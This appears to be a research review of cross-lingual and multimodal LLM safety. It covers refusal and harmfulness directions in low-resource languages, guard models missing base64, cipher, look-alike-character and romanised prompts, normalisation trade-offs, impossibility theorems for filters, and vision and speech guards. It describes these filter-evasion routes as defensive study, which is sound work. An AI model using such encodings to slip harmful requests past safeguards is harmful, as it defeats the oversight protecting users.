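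These results show that activations for prompts in low-resource languages contain some information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. That information may not be about harm. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests from a different collection, so a classifier could separate the two groups by topic or style.

### An apparent contradiction in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) came close to the opposite conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They studied Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi in Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their harmful prompts came from Do-Not-Answer, an English test. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these prompts and also rewrote them in more natural local wording.

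The main measure in this study is the retained component, the percentage of the English signal that survives in the other language. If r_en is the harmful average minus the harmless average in English, and r_new is the same difference in the other language, then

retained component = 100 × (r_new · r_en) / (r_en · r_en).

It was below 10% in 11 of the 12 pairings of language and model. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%.

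Harmful and harmless prompts can be well separated even when the retained component is low. In the two-number example, r_en was (3, 4). Suppose the difference in Swahili is (1, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.6, where 1 means parallel and 0 means at a right angle. The retained component is only 12%, because the Swahili difference is also just a fifth as long as the English one. Along the English direction, the harmful and harmless averages are 0.6 apart. If the scores in each group have a standard deviation of 0.15, the AUC is still 0.998. The cosine, the retained component and the AUC measure different things, so two studies can report very different numbers for the same activations without conflicting.

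This can't fully reconcile Oppong and colleagues with Aziz and colleagues, because some retained components are negative. The table compares the two languages and two model families that both studies cover, using Oppong and colleagues' directly translated prompts.

| Model and language | Harmful refused (Aziz) | Harmless refused (Aziz) | Harmful refused after recalibration (Aziz) | Cosine with English (Oppong) | Retained component (Oppong) |
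|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Swahili | 22.9% | 9.0% | 56.6% | −0.02 | −1.1% |
| Qwen2.5, Amharic | 4.4% | 5.4% | 32.2% | −0.04 | −1.2% |
| Llama, Swahili | 38.6% | 0.8% | 53.7% | 0.46 | 27.3% |
| Llama, Amharic | 9.8% | 7.0% | 32.3% | −0.15 | −7.4% |

A negative value means harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones along the English direction. If both sets of scores were bell-shaped with equal spread, the AUC would be below 0.5, but Aziz and colleagues found AUCs far above chance even in their weakest cases.

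The most likely explanation is that the two studies chose their harmless prompts differently. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language. Oppong and colleagues took theirs from different collections. The English prompts came from a prompt-safety collection, the Amharic, Hausa and Swahili prompts from versions of a multilingual instruction collection called Aya, and the Twi prompts from English–Twi parallel text. The differences Oppong and colleagues measured therefore combine the effect of harm with the effect of changing collections.

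That second effect can be large. Suppose the Swahili difference would be (2, 2) with matched prompts, which retains 56% of the English signal. If the new collection shifts the harmless average by (3, 1), the measured difference becomes (−1, 1) and retains only 4%, even though the model processes the harmful prompts the same way.

The same problem affects another finding. Oppong and colleagues report that direct translations and local rewrites had nearly identical directions, with cosine similarities from 0.95 to 0.996, and conclude that the models treat them as similar in meaning. But both directions come from subtracting the same harmless average. If the harmless prompts differ a lot in style from the harmful ones, both directions will point the same way whatever effect the rewriting had.

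Oppong and colleagues also made these comparisons only at layer 16, while Aziz and colleagues used the layer where the direction had the strongest causal effect, which was layer 10 for Llama and layer 15 for Qwen. The difference probably matters less for Qwen, since layers 15 and 16 are adjacent.

The two studies agree more closely on behaviour, although they measured it differently. Oppong and colleagues estimated that the models had only about a 1% chance of starting a response with a phrase from a list of standard refusals. This estimate excludes refusals that are worded differently, which may be why it is so much lower than the refusal rates in the table.

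The native speakers' notes offer some evidence that models have trouble with the language itself, a more basic failure than missing the harm. Qwen answered one Twi prompt in French, saying that the text seemed to be Wolof, and answered an Amharic one in Chinese. Oppong and colleagues also say that Mistral clearly understood a harmful request in Swahili and complied, but according to the note printed with that exchange, the model had only a limited understanding of the prompt. Compliance alone doesn't prove that the model recognised the request as harmful.

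### Harmless prompts that look harmful

The question about taking a sticker off a bike is a harder test than a request for a recipe, because it resembles the question about stealing one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, compared the two kinds of test across languages. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages. In the easy test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions. In the hard test, they came from XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, together with harmful prompts for contrast. (The paper describes the harmful contrast prompts as safe, apparently by mistake.)

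The easy test set has obvious shortcuts. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.69 on that set, compared with 0.53 on the hard one.

Aziz and colleagues also tested refusals in eight of the languages, so the results for Qwen2.5 7B can be compared.

| Language | AUC, ordinary harmless prompts (Balani and Panda) | AUC, look-alike harmless prompts (Balani and Panda) | Harmful prompts refused (Aziz) |
|---|---|---|---|
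| English | 1.00 | 0.997 | 89.5% |
| French | 1.00 | 0.993 | 85.1% |
| Spanish | 1.00 | 0.990 | 85.7% |
| Chinese | 1.00 | 0.964 | 81.3% |
| Arabic | 1.00 | 0.961 | 82.5% |
| Hindi | 1.00 | 0.931 | 66.3% |
| Swahili | 0.99 | 0.786 | 22.9% |
| Amharic | 0.98 | 0.561 | 4.4% |

Aziz and colleagues found that the signal remains in every language with ordinary harmless prompts. With harmless prompts that look harmful, it is much weaker in Swahili and almost gone in Amharic. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results (0.77 for Swahili and 0.55 for Amharic).

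The languages rank in almost the same order by refusal rate as by AUC on look-alikes, as we would expect if Qwen refuses less in some languages because it recognises harm less well in them. This pattern across eight languages doesn't prove that explanation, since a shortage of training text could weaken recognition and refusal separately. But it seems unlikely that Qwen recognises harm as well in Amharic as in English and merely fails to act on it.

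Poor translation could be an alternative explanation. Balani and Panda used a small translation model and checked its quality by translating the text back into English and comparing it with the original. Amharic scored worst. Translation quality can't easily explain the Telugu result, though. Telugu translations scored about the same as Arabic and Vietnamese ones, but AUC fell by 0.21 between the easy and hard tests in Telugu, compared with 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese.

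That check isn't conclusive, because look-alike prompts may be unusually easy to mistranslate. A harmless question about killing a computer program uses "kill" figuratively, and a literal translation could make it sound violent or meaningless. The translation measure compares strings of characters, so it could miss such an error. Native speakers would have to check the prompts to rule out these errors.

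Splitting words into many tokens may also contribute to the loss of separation. Qwen's tokenizer used about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original, and about five in Amharic. Languages with more tokens per word tended to lose more separation, but Hindi also needed about five and lost little. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't distinguish the effect of tokenization from that of scarce training data.

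Other results also suggest that the harmfulness score depends partly on obvious wording. When Aziz and colleagues tested their classifiers on IndoSafety, an Indonesian test, the classifiers did worst on privacy leaks, misleading information and excessive reliance on chatbots. The researchers note that such prompts are worded less directly than many requests about weapons or illegal acts.

Resetting the threshold can still help when the score mixes meaning and style, because the score may still contain enough information to tell harmful requests from recipes. The same threshold could fail on the harmless bike question. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals of harmless requests only on ordinary prompts, so the rate is probably higher than their 12.7% for harmless requests that sound harmful.

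Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (*Minionese*, 2026) matched the wording of harmful and harmless prompts in 18 languages and used a separate classifier for each language. The classifiers separated harmful from harmless prompts well (an AUC of at least 0.85) in most languages, including Swahili, but performed near chance for Yoruba and Zulu in the later layers. Unlike Balani and Panda, they trained each classifier on examples in its own language. Swahili activations may therefore contain a usable signal that a classifier trained on English doesn't find.

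### From recognition to refusal

Kompella and Mahajan provide the clearest case of a model that recognises harm and fails to refuse. They paired each harmful request with a matched harmless one in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. At layer 11 of Sarvam-30B, the harmfulness directions in the Indian languages had a cosine similarity of about 0.90 with the English one. Because the harmless prompts were matched, differences between prompt collections can't explain this result.

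The English signal was still stronger. Before scaling, the difference between the harmful and harmless averages had a length of 37.4 in English and between 22 and 25 in the other languages. Combining these lengths with the cosine gives a retained component of roughly 53% to 60%, far above most of the values Oppong and colleagues found for African languages. Sarvam-30B was built for these Indian languages, so it may handle them better than Qwen handles Amharic.

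Kompella and Mahajan also computed a refusal direction from the difference between answers in which the model refused and those in which it complied. This direction was almost at right angles to the harmfulness direction at every layer, and the change associated with refusal was largest near the end of the network. The harmfulness signal still influences refusals, however. When the researchers strengthened it, the model refused 65% of the harmful prompts it had previously answered and only 4% of the harmless ones. An equally strong change in a random direction made it refuse about 13% of the harmful prompts.

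Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialised parts, called experts. At layer 11, five to seven of the ten experts most closely associated with harm in English were also among the top ten in each Indian language. At the last layer, at most two were. The model may therefore recognise harm with largely shared experts but write its refusals with experts specific to each language, some of which may have had little safety training. Kompella and Mahajan offer this as a possible mechanism but haven't shown that it causes the gap between languages. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a second mixture-of-experts model, had a similar drop in overlap and answered 28% of harmful prompts in the Indian languages, compared with 7% in English.

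These tests require access to activations, so all the results come from open models. The models have 7 to 30 billion parameters, and most are much less capable than the strongest current systems. Even models of similar size differ widely, as Gemma and Qwen do in Swahili.

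## What happens when the model can decode a text that its filter cannot?

If a model can decode a message that its filter cannot, the filter has to classify the message without access to its meaning. Both ordinary typing habits and deliberate ciphers can cause this. The table lists some ways of writing about a bike, ordered by how much work a reader must do to recover the meaning.

| Written form | Example | What the reader has to do |
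|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "byke" | Find the nearest word |
| Look-alike character | "bіke", with a Cyrillic і | Replace one character |
| Romanised or mixed writing | "main bike theek karunga" (Hindi for "I'll fix the bike") | Recognise the language and the spelling |
| Machine encoding | "YmlrZQ==" (base64) | Run a published procedure |
| Cipher | "cjlf" (each letter moved one place) | Find the rule, then apply it |

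### Why a cipher is not like a foreign language

A language model learns the Swahili word "baiskeli" from the sentences around it, just as it learns "bicycle", and can then go straight from the tokens to the meaning. A word has no fixed spelling in base64, because the encoding converts text three bytes at a time and the result depends on where the word starts. "bike" becomes "YmlrZQ==", but with a space in front it becomes "IGJpa2U=". A model that has seen plenty of base64 may recognise common fragments, but it generally has to decode the text before it can interpret the words.

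With a cipher, the reader also needs the rule. If the cipher shifts the alphabet, a filter could easily find the rule by trying all 25 shifts. But if the letters can be swapped in any order, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible rules, and "cjlf" could stand for "bike", "lock" or any other string of four different letters.

An encoded message keeps all its information because the encoding is reversible, so a classifier that can decode it could separate harmful messages from harmless ones as well as it could in plain text. A filter that doesn't decode the message can use only surface features, such as length. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) found that the guard model Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of a set of harmful prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% in five encoded forms.

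### Cleaning up text before the filter reads it

Some filters convert text to a standard form before classifying it, a step called normalisation. Suppose such a filter receives the harmless message "𝔗ake my bіke to the café: YmlrZQ==", in which the 𝔗 is a decorative character, the і in "bіke" is Cyrillic, and the é is a plain e followed by a separate accent.

| Step | What it changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
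| Unicode form NFC | Joins the e and its accent into one character | 𝔗ake my bіke to the café: YmlrZQ== |
| Unicode form NFKC | Also replaces the decorative 𝔗 | Take my bіke to the café: YmlrZQ== |
| Look-alike table | Replaces the Cyrillic і | Take my bike to the café: YmlrZQ== |
| Base64 decoder | Decodes the last part | Take my bike to the café: bike |

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, defines two kinds of equivalence, as *Data interference* (2025) explains. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, like the two versions of é. Compatible characters share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance, like T and 𝔗. NFC merges only canonically equivalent characters, while NFKC merges both kinds. A Cyrillic і and a Latin i are not equivalent in either sense, so no Unicode normalization form merges them. *Stringalign* (2026), a paper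 on a tool for checking transcriptions, notes that Unicode publishes separate lists of such look-alikes.

Romanised text also needs script conversion. For the Hindi sentence in the first table, the converter should change "main" to मैं, meaning "I". But "main" is also an English word, and Hindi speakers often mix in English, so the converter has to infer the language of each word. It also has to handle different spellings of the same word, such as "theek" and "thik".

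Normalisation can restore much of the lost accuracy. *Baszta* (2026), on a safety classifier for Polish, tested six kinds of surface change, including look-alike characters, extra spaces and repeated letters. Together they lowered the average macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalisation recovered about 7 of the 9 points lost. It also cut the share of verdicts that changed from 8.7% to 3.0%, and to zero for look-alikes. This is close to a best case, because the developers had made the changes themselves and knew what to reverse.

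Other evidence comes from detectors of machine-written text, which are also classifiers that read tokens. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), look-alike characters defeated one detector in 41% of cases. Unicode normalization (NFKC) did not change that figure, but using a table to replace look-alikes with the characters they resemble cut it to 2%.

### What normalisation breaks

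Cleaning steps designed for English can damage other languages. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a pipeline for detecting machine-written text that removes accents and every invisible formatting character. Deleting the accent from "café" does little harm, but in Hindi the marks attached to letters include vowels, and deleting them all would reduce both में ("in") and मैं ("I") to म. Standard Persian spelling uses an invisible character inside many common verbs, which the pipeline would also remove. A table that replaces look-alike letters with Latin ones can also garble ordinary Russian, turning the word оса ("wasp") into "oca". A filter can avoid this mistake by replacing look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets.

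A longer table of look-alike characters can be worse than a short one. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) compared two tables on nine detectors of machine-written text. Unicode's full list removed 98% of the substituted characters, compared with 62% for a shorter, hand-picked table. But the full list failed to restore detection and caused false alarms on unaltered human writing for four of the nine detectors, while the short table caused none.

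Decoders have a similar problem, because ordinary words can be valid code. The word "bike" is valid base64, and decoding it gives "n)" followed by an unprintable character. A filter therefore has to classify the original text as well as any decoded versions, and each extra version adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter checked ten versions, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly flag almost 10% of harmless messages.

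A filter can only decode formats that its developers thought of. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by AI agents, reports that an input scanner caught look-alike and invisible characters but would need an added decoder for base64. The paper didn't test formats nested inside one another, but suggests decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing. That would handle any nesting of known formats. But any reversible rule for rewriting text is an encoding, so people can always invent one that the filter has no decoder for.

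### Typing errors and informal Russian

Russian speakers who forget to switch their keyboard from English produce a string of Latin letters and punctuation. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) trained a small guard model on text like this, but an early version still missed 67.5% of the harmful requests in this form. The training examples and the test had used conversion tables that disagreed on six of the alphabet's 33 letters. After the developers matched the tables and rebalanced the training data, the miss rate fell to 12.5%. They made both changes together, so the tables may not explain the whole improvement. The guard still flagged 26% of harmless requests typed this way.

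Oblakov and colleagues compared 15 guards on 345 harmful Russian requests, in clean text and in eight altered versions. These included the keyboard error, Latin spelling, inserted symbols, odd capitals and informal rewriting. The table shows six of the guards.

| Guard | Missed, clean | Missed, altered | False alarms, clean | False alarms, altered | F1, clean | F1, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
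| Qwen3Guard 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| PolyGuard 0.5B | 22% | 41% | 4% | 8% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% | 0.49 | 0.78 |

Twelve of the 15 guards missed more harmful requests in altered text. The other three, all versions of Llama Guard, missed fewer but flagged more harmless ones, as if they treated unfamiliar text as a sign of harm. F1 is misleading here because only 8% of the clean requests are harmful, compared with 43% of the altered ones. Most of the guards have a higher F1 on altered text, including Qwen3Guard, whose score rises from 0.80 to 0.89 even though it misses more harmful requests and flags more harmless ones.

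The false-alarm columns are less comparable than the misses because the clean set also contains harmless requests that have no altered version. In a matched comparison that Oblakov and colleagues give for their own guard, false alarms rose from 5.3% to 13.9%. The guard missed informally rewritten requests most often (30.7%), and its training had not included that alteration. Over six rounds of added training data, the guard repeatedly caught more altered harmful requests but flagged more altered harmless ones, or flagged fewer harmless ones but missed more harmful ones.

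### Romanised and mixed Bangla

Kabir and colleagues gave three guards the same 1,351 unsafe Bangla prompts in each of three written forms. They also asked six general-purpose models to classify the prompts. The table shows how many prompts each system labelled safe.

| Classifier | Bangla script | Mixed with another language | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57% | 60% | 52% |
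| PolyGuard 7B | 33% | 35% | 60% |
| IndicGuard 4B | 30% | 32% | 63% |
| Average of six general-purpose models | 47% | 49% | 63% |

PolyGuard and IndicGuard, a guard for ten Indian languages, missed about twice as many unsafe prompts in Latin letters as in Bangla script. Mixing in English, Hindi or Urdu words had little effect, perhaps because about 60% of the words stayed in Bangla. The overall miss rates depend partly on what counts as unsafe. Almost a quarter of the "unsafe" prompts are insults or other offensive remarks that don't ask for harmful help, and a guard might reasonably pass them. That can't explain the higher miss rates in Latin letters, because the prompts are the same in both scripts. Software romanised the prompts and nobody checked the output by hand, so the results may differ for the varied spellings that people actually use.

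Kabir and colleagues then trained a small classifier on one written form at a time. The version trained on Bangla script had a macro F1 of 87.2 on Bangla script but only 39.4 on Latin letters. The version trained on Latin letters scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script. The base model had seen matching texts in both scripts during pretraining, but that wasn't enough for the safety training to transfer between them. Training on all three written forms gave good scores on each.

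A prompt that the filter misses does harm only if the guarded model understands it. Without a guard, GPT-4.1 mini complied with 44% of the more serious harmful prompts in Bangla script and 53% in Latin letters. Command A+ complied less often in Latin letters (18%, compared with 32% in Bangla script), but it gave far fewer suitable replies to the merely offensive prompts, which suggests that it didn't understand them. Averaged over the six models, compliance was about the same in both scripts, at 36% and 34%. Adding IndicGuard as a filter lowered it by 19 percentage points in Bangla script but only 11 in Latin letters.

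Large models may understand text that small ones cannot. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) tested models on general tasks with instructions in romanised Indian languages mixed with English. At the heaviest level of mixing, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell from a baseline of 69% to 61%, while Llama 3.2 1B's fell from 24% to 12%. Guard models are often small, but size alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a model loses, since Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2 points.

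### A theorem about fast filters

A developer can teach a filter more scripts and formats, but there is a theoretical limit to what a fast filter can catch. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts such that the model gives harmful answers to the harmful prompts, but no filter much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent ones.

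The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but others can solve it only through a long series of steps. Each step depends on the one before, so extra processors don't help. The standard example uses repeated squaring, where each result is squared and reduced to its remainder after division by a fixed number. Starting with 2 and dividing by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16 and so on, and the tenth result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can skip the sequence. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and this exponent can be replaced by its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes, nobody knows a comparable shortcut that works without the factors. Cryptographers widely believe that none exists for ordinary computers, but they haven't proved it.

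The theorem also assumes that the filter can query the model during training but can't see the model's weights, that it must accept innocent prompts (otherwise it could block everything), and that harmful prompts are rare among all possible messages. Under these conditions, the model in the proof behaves normally on almost all innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would probably not reveal the problem.

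"Much faster" here means that if the model takes about t steps per token, the filter takes far fewer than t^ε steps, where ε is a constant between 0 and 1 that the proof doesn't specify. For a model that takes 10¹² steps, an ε of 0.5 would limit the theorem to filters that take far fewer than a million steps. With an ε of 0.9, the limit would be about 63 billion, a sixteenth of the model's steps. Ball and colleagues point out that even a guard with 12 billion parameters is much smaller than the leading models, but this doesn't establish that the difference is large enough for the theorem to apply.

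### Can judgment be separated from intelligence?

In 2025, Ball and colleagues concluded from this result that an aligned AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. If a filter needs about as much computation as the model to understand a request, a small external one isn't enough. The 2026 version has a new title, and its abstract omits the claim about intelligence and judgment, but it still concludes that external filters cannot make a model safe.

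The model in the proof is easy to criticise because Ball and colleagues designed it to fail, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. In *Lecture 18*, their notes on a lecture that Gluch gave at MIT, Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) write that the theorem doesn't show that any particular deployed model is vulnerable. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) makes the much broader claim that the results should hold for every filter-based system.

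Ball and colleagues reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have been exploited before. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over 60 million dollars through the cryptocurrency network Ethereum by using a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical. This is a good reason to take the mechanism seriously, especially as current models can already decode some ciphers. But the theorem proves only that such a model exists. Estimating how often a real filter will fail requires measurements like those on Russian and Bangla.

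The theorem also leaves open whether a filter as powerful as the model could work. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone who had and trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. An operator may still use the two for different jobs, since a model trained only to judge requests might be easier to check than one that must also answer them.

Giving a filter more computing power doesn't guarantee that it will classify prompts more accurately, though. Kabir and colleagues simulated using each of their six models as its own filter, refusing any prompt it had classified as harmful. Compliance with harmful prompts in Bangla script fell only from 36% to 30%. Each filter had the same computing power as the model it protected, and the models could interpret many of these prompts well enough to answer them, but they didn't reliably classify them as harmful.

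Filters also have options that the theorem excludes. The theorem's harmful prompts look just like innocent ones, but a base64 string or a simple cipher usually looks odd. A filter can send messages it can't read for a slower check, though this also delays programmers who paste in encoded data for good reasons. A classifier can also use the guarded model's activations, as the one built by Verma and colleagues does, to benefit from decoding the model has already done. This works only if the model decodes the message before the point where the classifier reads the activations. If the model decodes it gradually while writing its answer, the classifier has to keep checking as the answer grows.

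### Checking the answer instead

When a model answers an encoded request in plain language, an output filter can read the answer without decoding anything. Ball and colleagues proved a separate theorem about output filters, but it covers a different situation. They showed that for any language model, there is a second model with a similar running time that can produce outputs that are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can tell these outputs from the first model's harmless ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. This result also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

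In the proof, working out whether an output is harmful takes far more time than the filter has. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that if the measure of harm were computable, it would itself be a filter. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers to cut costs. The theorem is therefore about harm that becomes clear only later, and it doesn't imply that a filter would miss plain instructions for stealing a bike.

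### Do more checks bring the harmful rate to zero?

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) ask in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* whether a filter could eliminate harmful answers by examining more of them. They note that safety training often makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. They argue, with proof sketches, that a filter limited to a fixed number of queries to the model must let some harm through.

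In Dutt and colleagues' experiments, a filter collected up to 64 answers to each prompt and returned one that scored as low-risk. With the simplest filter, the harmful rate for Llama 3.2 3B fell from 42% with one answer to 28% with 16 and 26% with 64. For the much larger Nemotron-3-Super 120B, it fell from 24% to 12% and then 9%. They describe this as a plateau above zero, although Nemotron's rate still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 answers. They used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, and they acknowledge that no human checked the labels.

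Their general claim holds only if the filter must return one of the model's answers, as the filters in the experiments had to. A real guard can return a fixed refusal instead. A guard that always refused would be useless, but its harmful rate would be zero. Ball and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the filter to accept innocent prompts.

The remaining failures more likely come from prompts that the model nearly always answers harmfully, or from harm that the filter's scoring rule doesn't detect, than from too few queries. If each answer had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, the chance of all 16 being harmful would be less than one in a million, and a filter that recognised harm perfectly would almost always find a safe one. Dutt and colleagues report that many of the answers that got through presented harmful content as education or analysis, which their keyword-based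 scoring missed.

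## Do images and speech get through where the same words in text are caught?

Recent speech models refuse a harmful request about as often when it is spoken as when it is written. They do much worse when the risk lies in the voice or the background sound, and some widely used guard models miss most harm that is evident only from an image. Images can also change how often models refuse, regardless of content. Attaching a blank image raises or lowers the refusal rate of many open models.

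### How a language model takes in pictures and sound

Developers often add speech to a language model that has already had safety training in text. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, describe the usual design. An audio encoder E turns a recording a into a series of vectors (lists of numbers). A smaller network called a projector, P, converts them into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for text tokens:

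e = P(E(a))

The language model processes these vectors together with any written text. Models that accept pictures work in much the same way, using an image encoder. A picture can take up far more tokens than the question that comes with it. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested several models with the same white canvas, which took up 260 tokens in Gemma 3 and 3,331 in InternVL3.5.

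If the spoken question about a stranger's bike lock passes through the encoder and projector intact, the language model can process it much like the written one. But a projector trained to help a model answer spoken questions doesn't necessarily help it refuse harmful ones. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) argue that speech models' refusals come from text training and that no speech-specific safety training reinforces them.

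The modality gap is the difference between a model's activations for the same content in two modalities. A large gap doesn't always affect refusals. If speech moves every activation by the same vector g, each harmfulness score changes by g · v, where v is the harmfulness direction. In the earlier two-number example, v was (0.6, 0.8), and the average scores were 6.2 for harmful prompts and 1.2 for harmless ones, so the halfway point was 3.7. A gap of (4, −3) has length 5 but changes no score, because 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. A gap of (−1, −3) has a length of only about 3.2 but lowers every score by 3. The average harmful prompt then scores 3.2, which is on the harmless side of the halfway point.

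### Words, pictures and combinations

Harm can reach a model through pictures and sound in three ways.

| Where the harm is | Example | What a filter must examine |
|---|---|---|
| In words shown or spoken | The bike-lock question in a voice message or a photographed note | The words |
| In the picture or sound itself | A violent photograph, or a recording of an extremist anthem | The picture or recording |
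| Only in the combination | "How do I take this off?" with a photo of the lock on a stranger's bike | Both together |

In the combination case, a text-only guard receives the same input whether the photo shows a lock or a sticker. It can only flag both requests or neither, so its balanced error on such a pair is 0.5. An image-only guard has a similar problem, because someone could send the photo of the lock just to ask its brand.

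### How well do vision guards work?

Many guards accept fewer kinds of input than the models they protect. In *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a test for systems that generate video with sound, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard read only the text even when a request included a picture. Three guards that accept pictures, including Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, read only the text when a request included a video. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) presents a single guard for text, images, video and audio. According to the same paper, Meta made Llama Guard 4 by cutting the general-purpose Llama 4 Scout down to 12 billion parameters and training it to classify text and images.

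*SingGuard* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares vision guards on eight collections of image-and-text requests. The table shows F1 on four of them and the average over all eight.

| Model | JailBreakV | VLGuard | SPA-VL | VLSBench | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision 11B | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
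| GuardReasoner-VL 7B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.1 (general-purpose) | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| LLaVAShield | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| SingGuard 8B | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.91 |

Llama Guard 4 does well on JailBreakV, where the text usually contains the harmful request, and very badly on VLSBench, where the written question is deliberately harmless and only the picture reveals the harm. If every item in VLSBench is harmful, as its purpose suggests, the guard's F1 of 0.12 means it caught about 6% of them. Llama Guard 4 accepts images as input, so a guard that accepts a modality may still fail to detect most of the harm in it.

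The high scores probably depend on test data that resembles the training data. SingGuard's developers trained it on separate portions of some of the collections they used for testing. LLaVAShield's developers built MMDS, one of the eight collections. Their guard scores 0.99 on users' requests in MMDS but 0.59 on SPA-VL.

A test that includes pictures may be solvable without them. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) reports scores of 77.9 for the text-only Qwen3Guard 8B and 77.7 for Llama Guard 4 on a set drawn from SPA-VL. The text presumably revealed much of the harm. SingGuard's developers measured a far lower score for Llama Guard 4 on SPA-VL, 0.53 (53 out of 100), so scores from different papers aren't comparable even when the collection has the same name.

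Guards can also judge pictures without any text. Given only the image, the 4-billion-parameter version of SingGuard had an average F1 of 0.91, compared with 0.86 for GuardReasoner-VL, the best open competitor. There is much less published evidence on how well guards catch pictures and text that are harmless alone but harmful together. SingGuard's developers reviewed eight earlier test sets and found that only MMDS covered such cases, and only partially. They built a new test set that includes them.

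### A blank picture can change refusals

Attack researchers have found that harmful content in a picture can make models more likely to comply. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of a picture with no content on 17 open models, some with written reasoning both on and off, for a total of 22 settings. Each setting received 655 harmful requests and 1,319 harmless ones that sounded risky, first as text alone and then with a blank white image. None of the requests mentioned an image.

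The study separates a moved threshold from a loss of separation, using a standard method called signal detection theory. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F is the share of harmless ones, then

separation d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.977) = 2. For example, Qwen3-VL 2B refused 90.1% of harmful requests and 40.0% of harmless ones in text, so c = −½ (1.29 − 0.25) = −0.52. With the blank image it refused 96.8% and 74.1%, so c = −½ (1.85 + 0.65) = −1.25. The threshold dropped by 0.73, which means that the model refused more of everything. Its separation also fell, from about 1.5 to 1.2.

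The table shows six of the settings. A positive threshold shift means that the model refuses more with the image.

| Model | Harmful refused, text → image | Harmless refused, text → image | Threshold shift | Change in separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 90.1% → 96.8% | 40.0% → 74.1% | +0.73 | −0.34 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.9% → 92.5% | 4.5% → 15.6% | +0.69 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.8 27B, reasoning on | 92.7% → 91.6% | 40.9% → 45.3% | +0.03 | −0.19 |
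| Pixtral 12B | 48.2% → 23.8% | 3.6% → 4.2% | −0.29 | −0.75 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B Thinking | 97.5% → 93.4% | 50.8% → 27.8% | −0.54 | +0.11 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B Clean | 61.8% → 29.3% | 20.9% → 4.8% | −0.85 | +0.01 |

The threshold shifted clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, becoming stricter in 10 and looser in 7. In 14 settings the image clearly changed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, and the two always moved in the same direction. For most models, the image works more like a change of threshold than a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The main exception is Pixtral, which refused half as many harmful requests with the image but about the same share of harmless ones.

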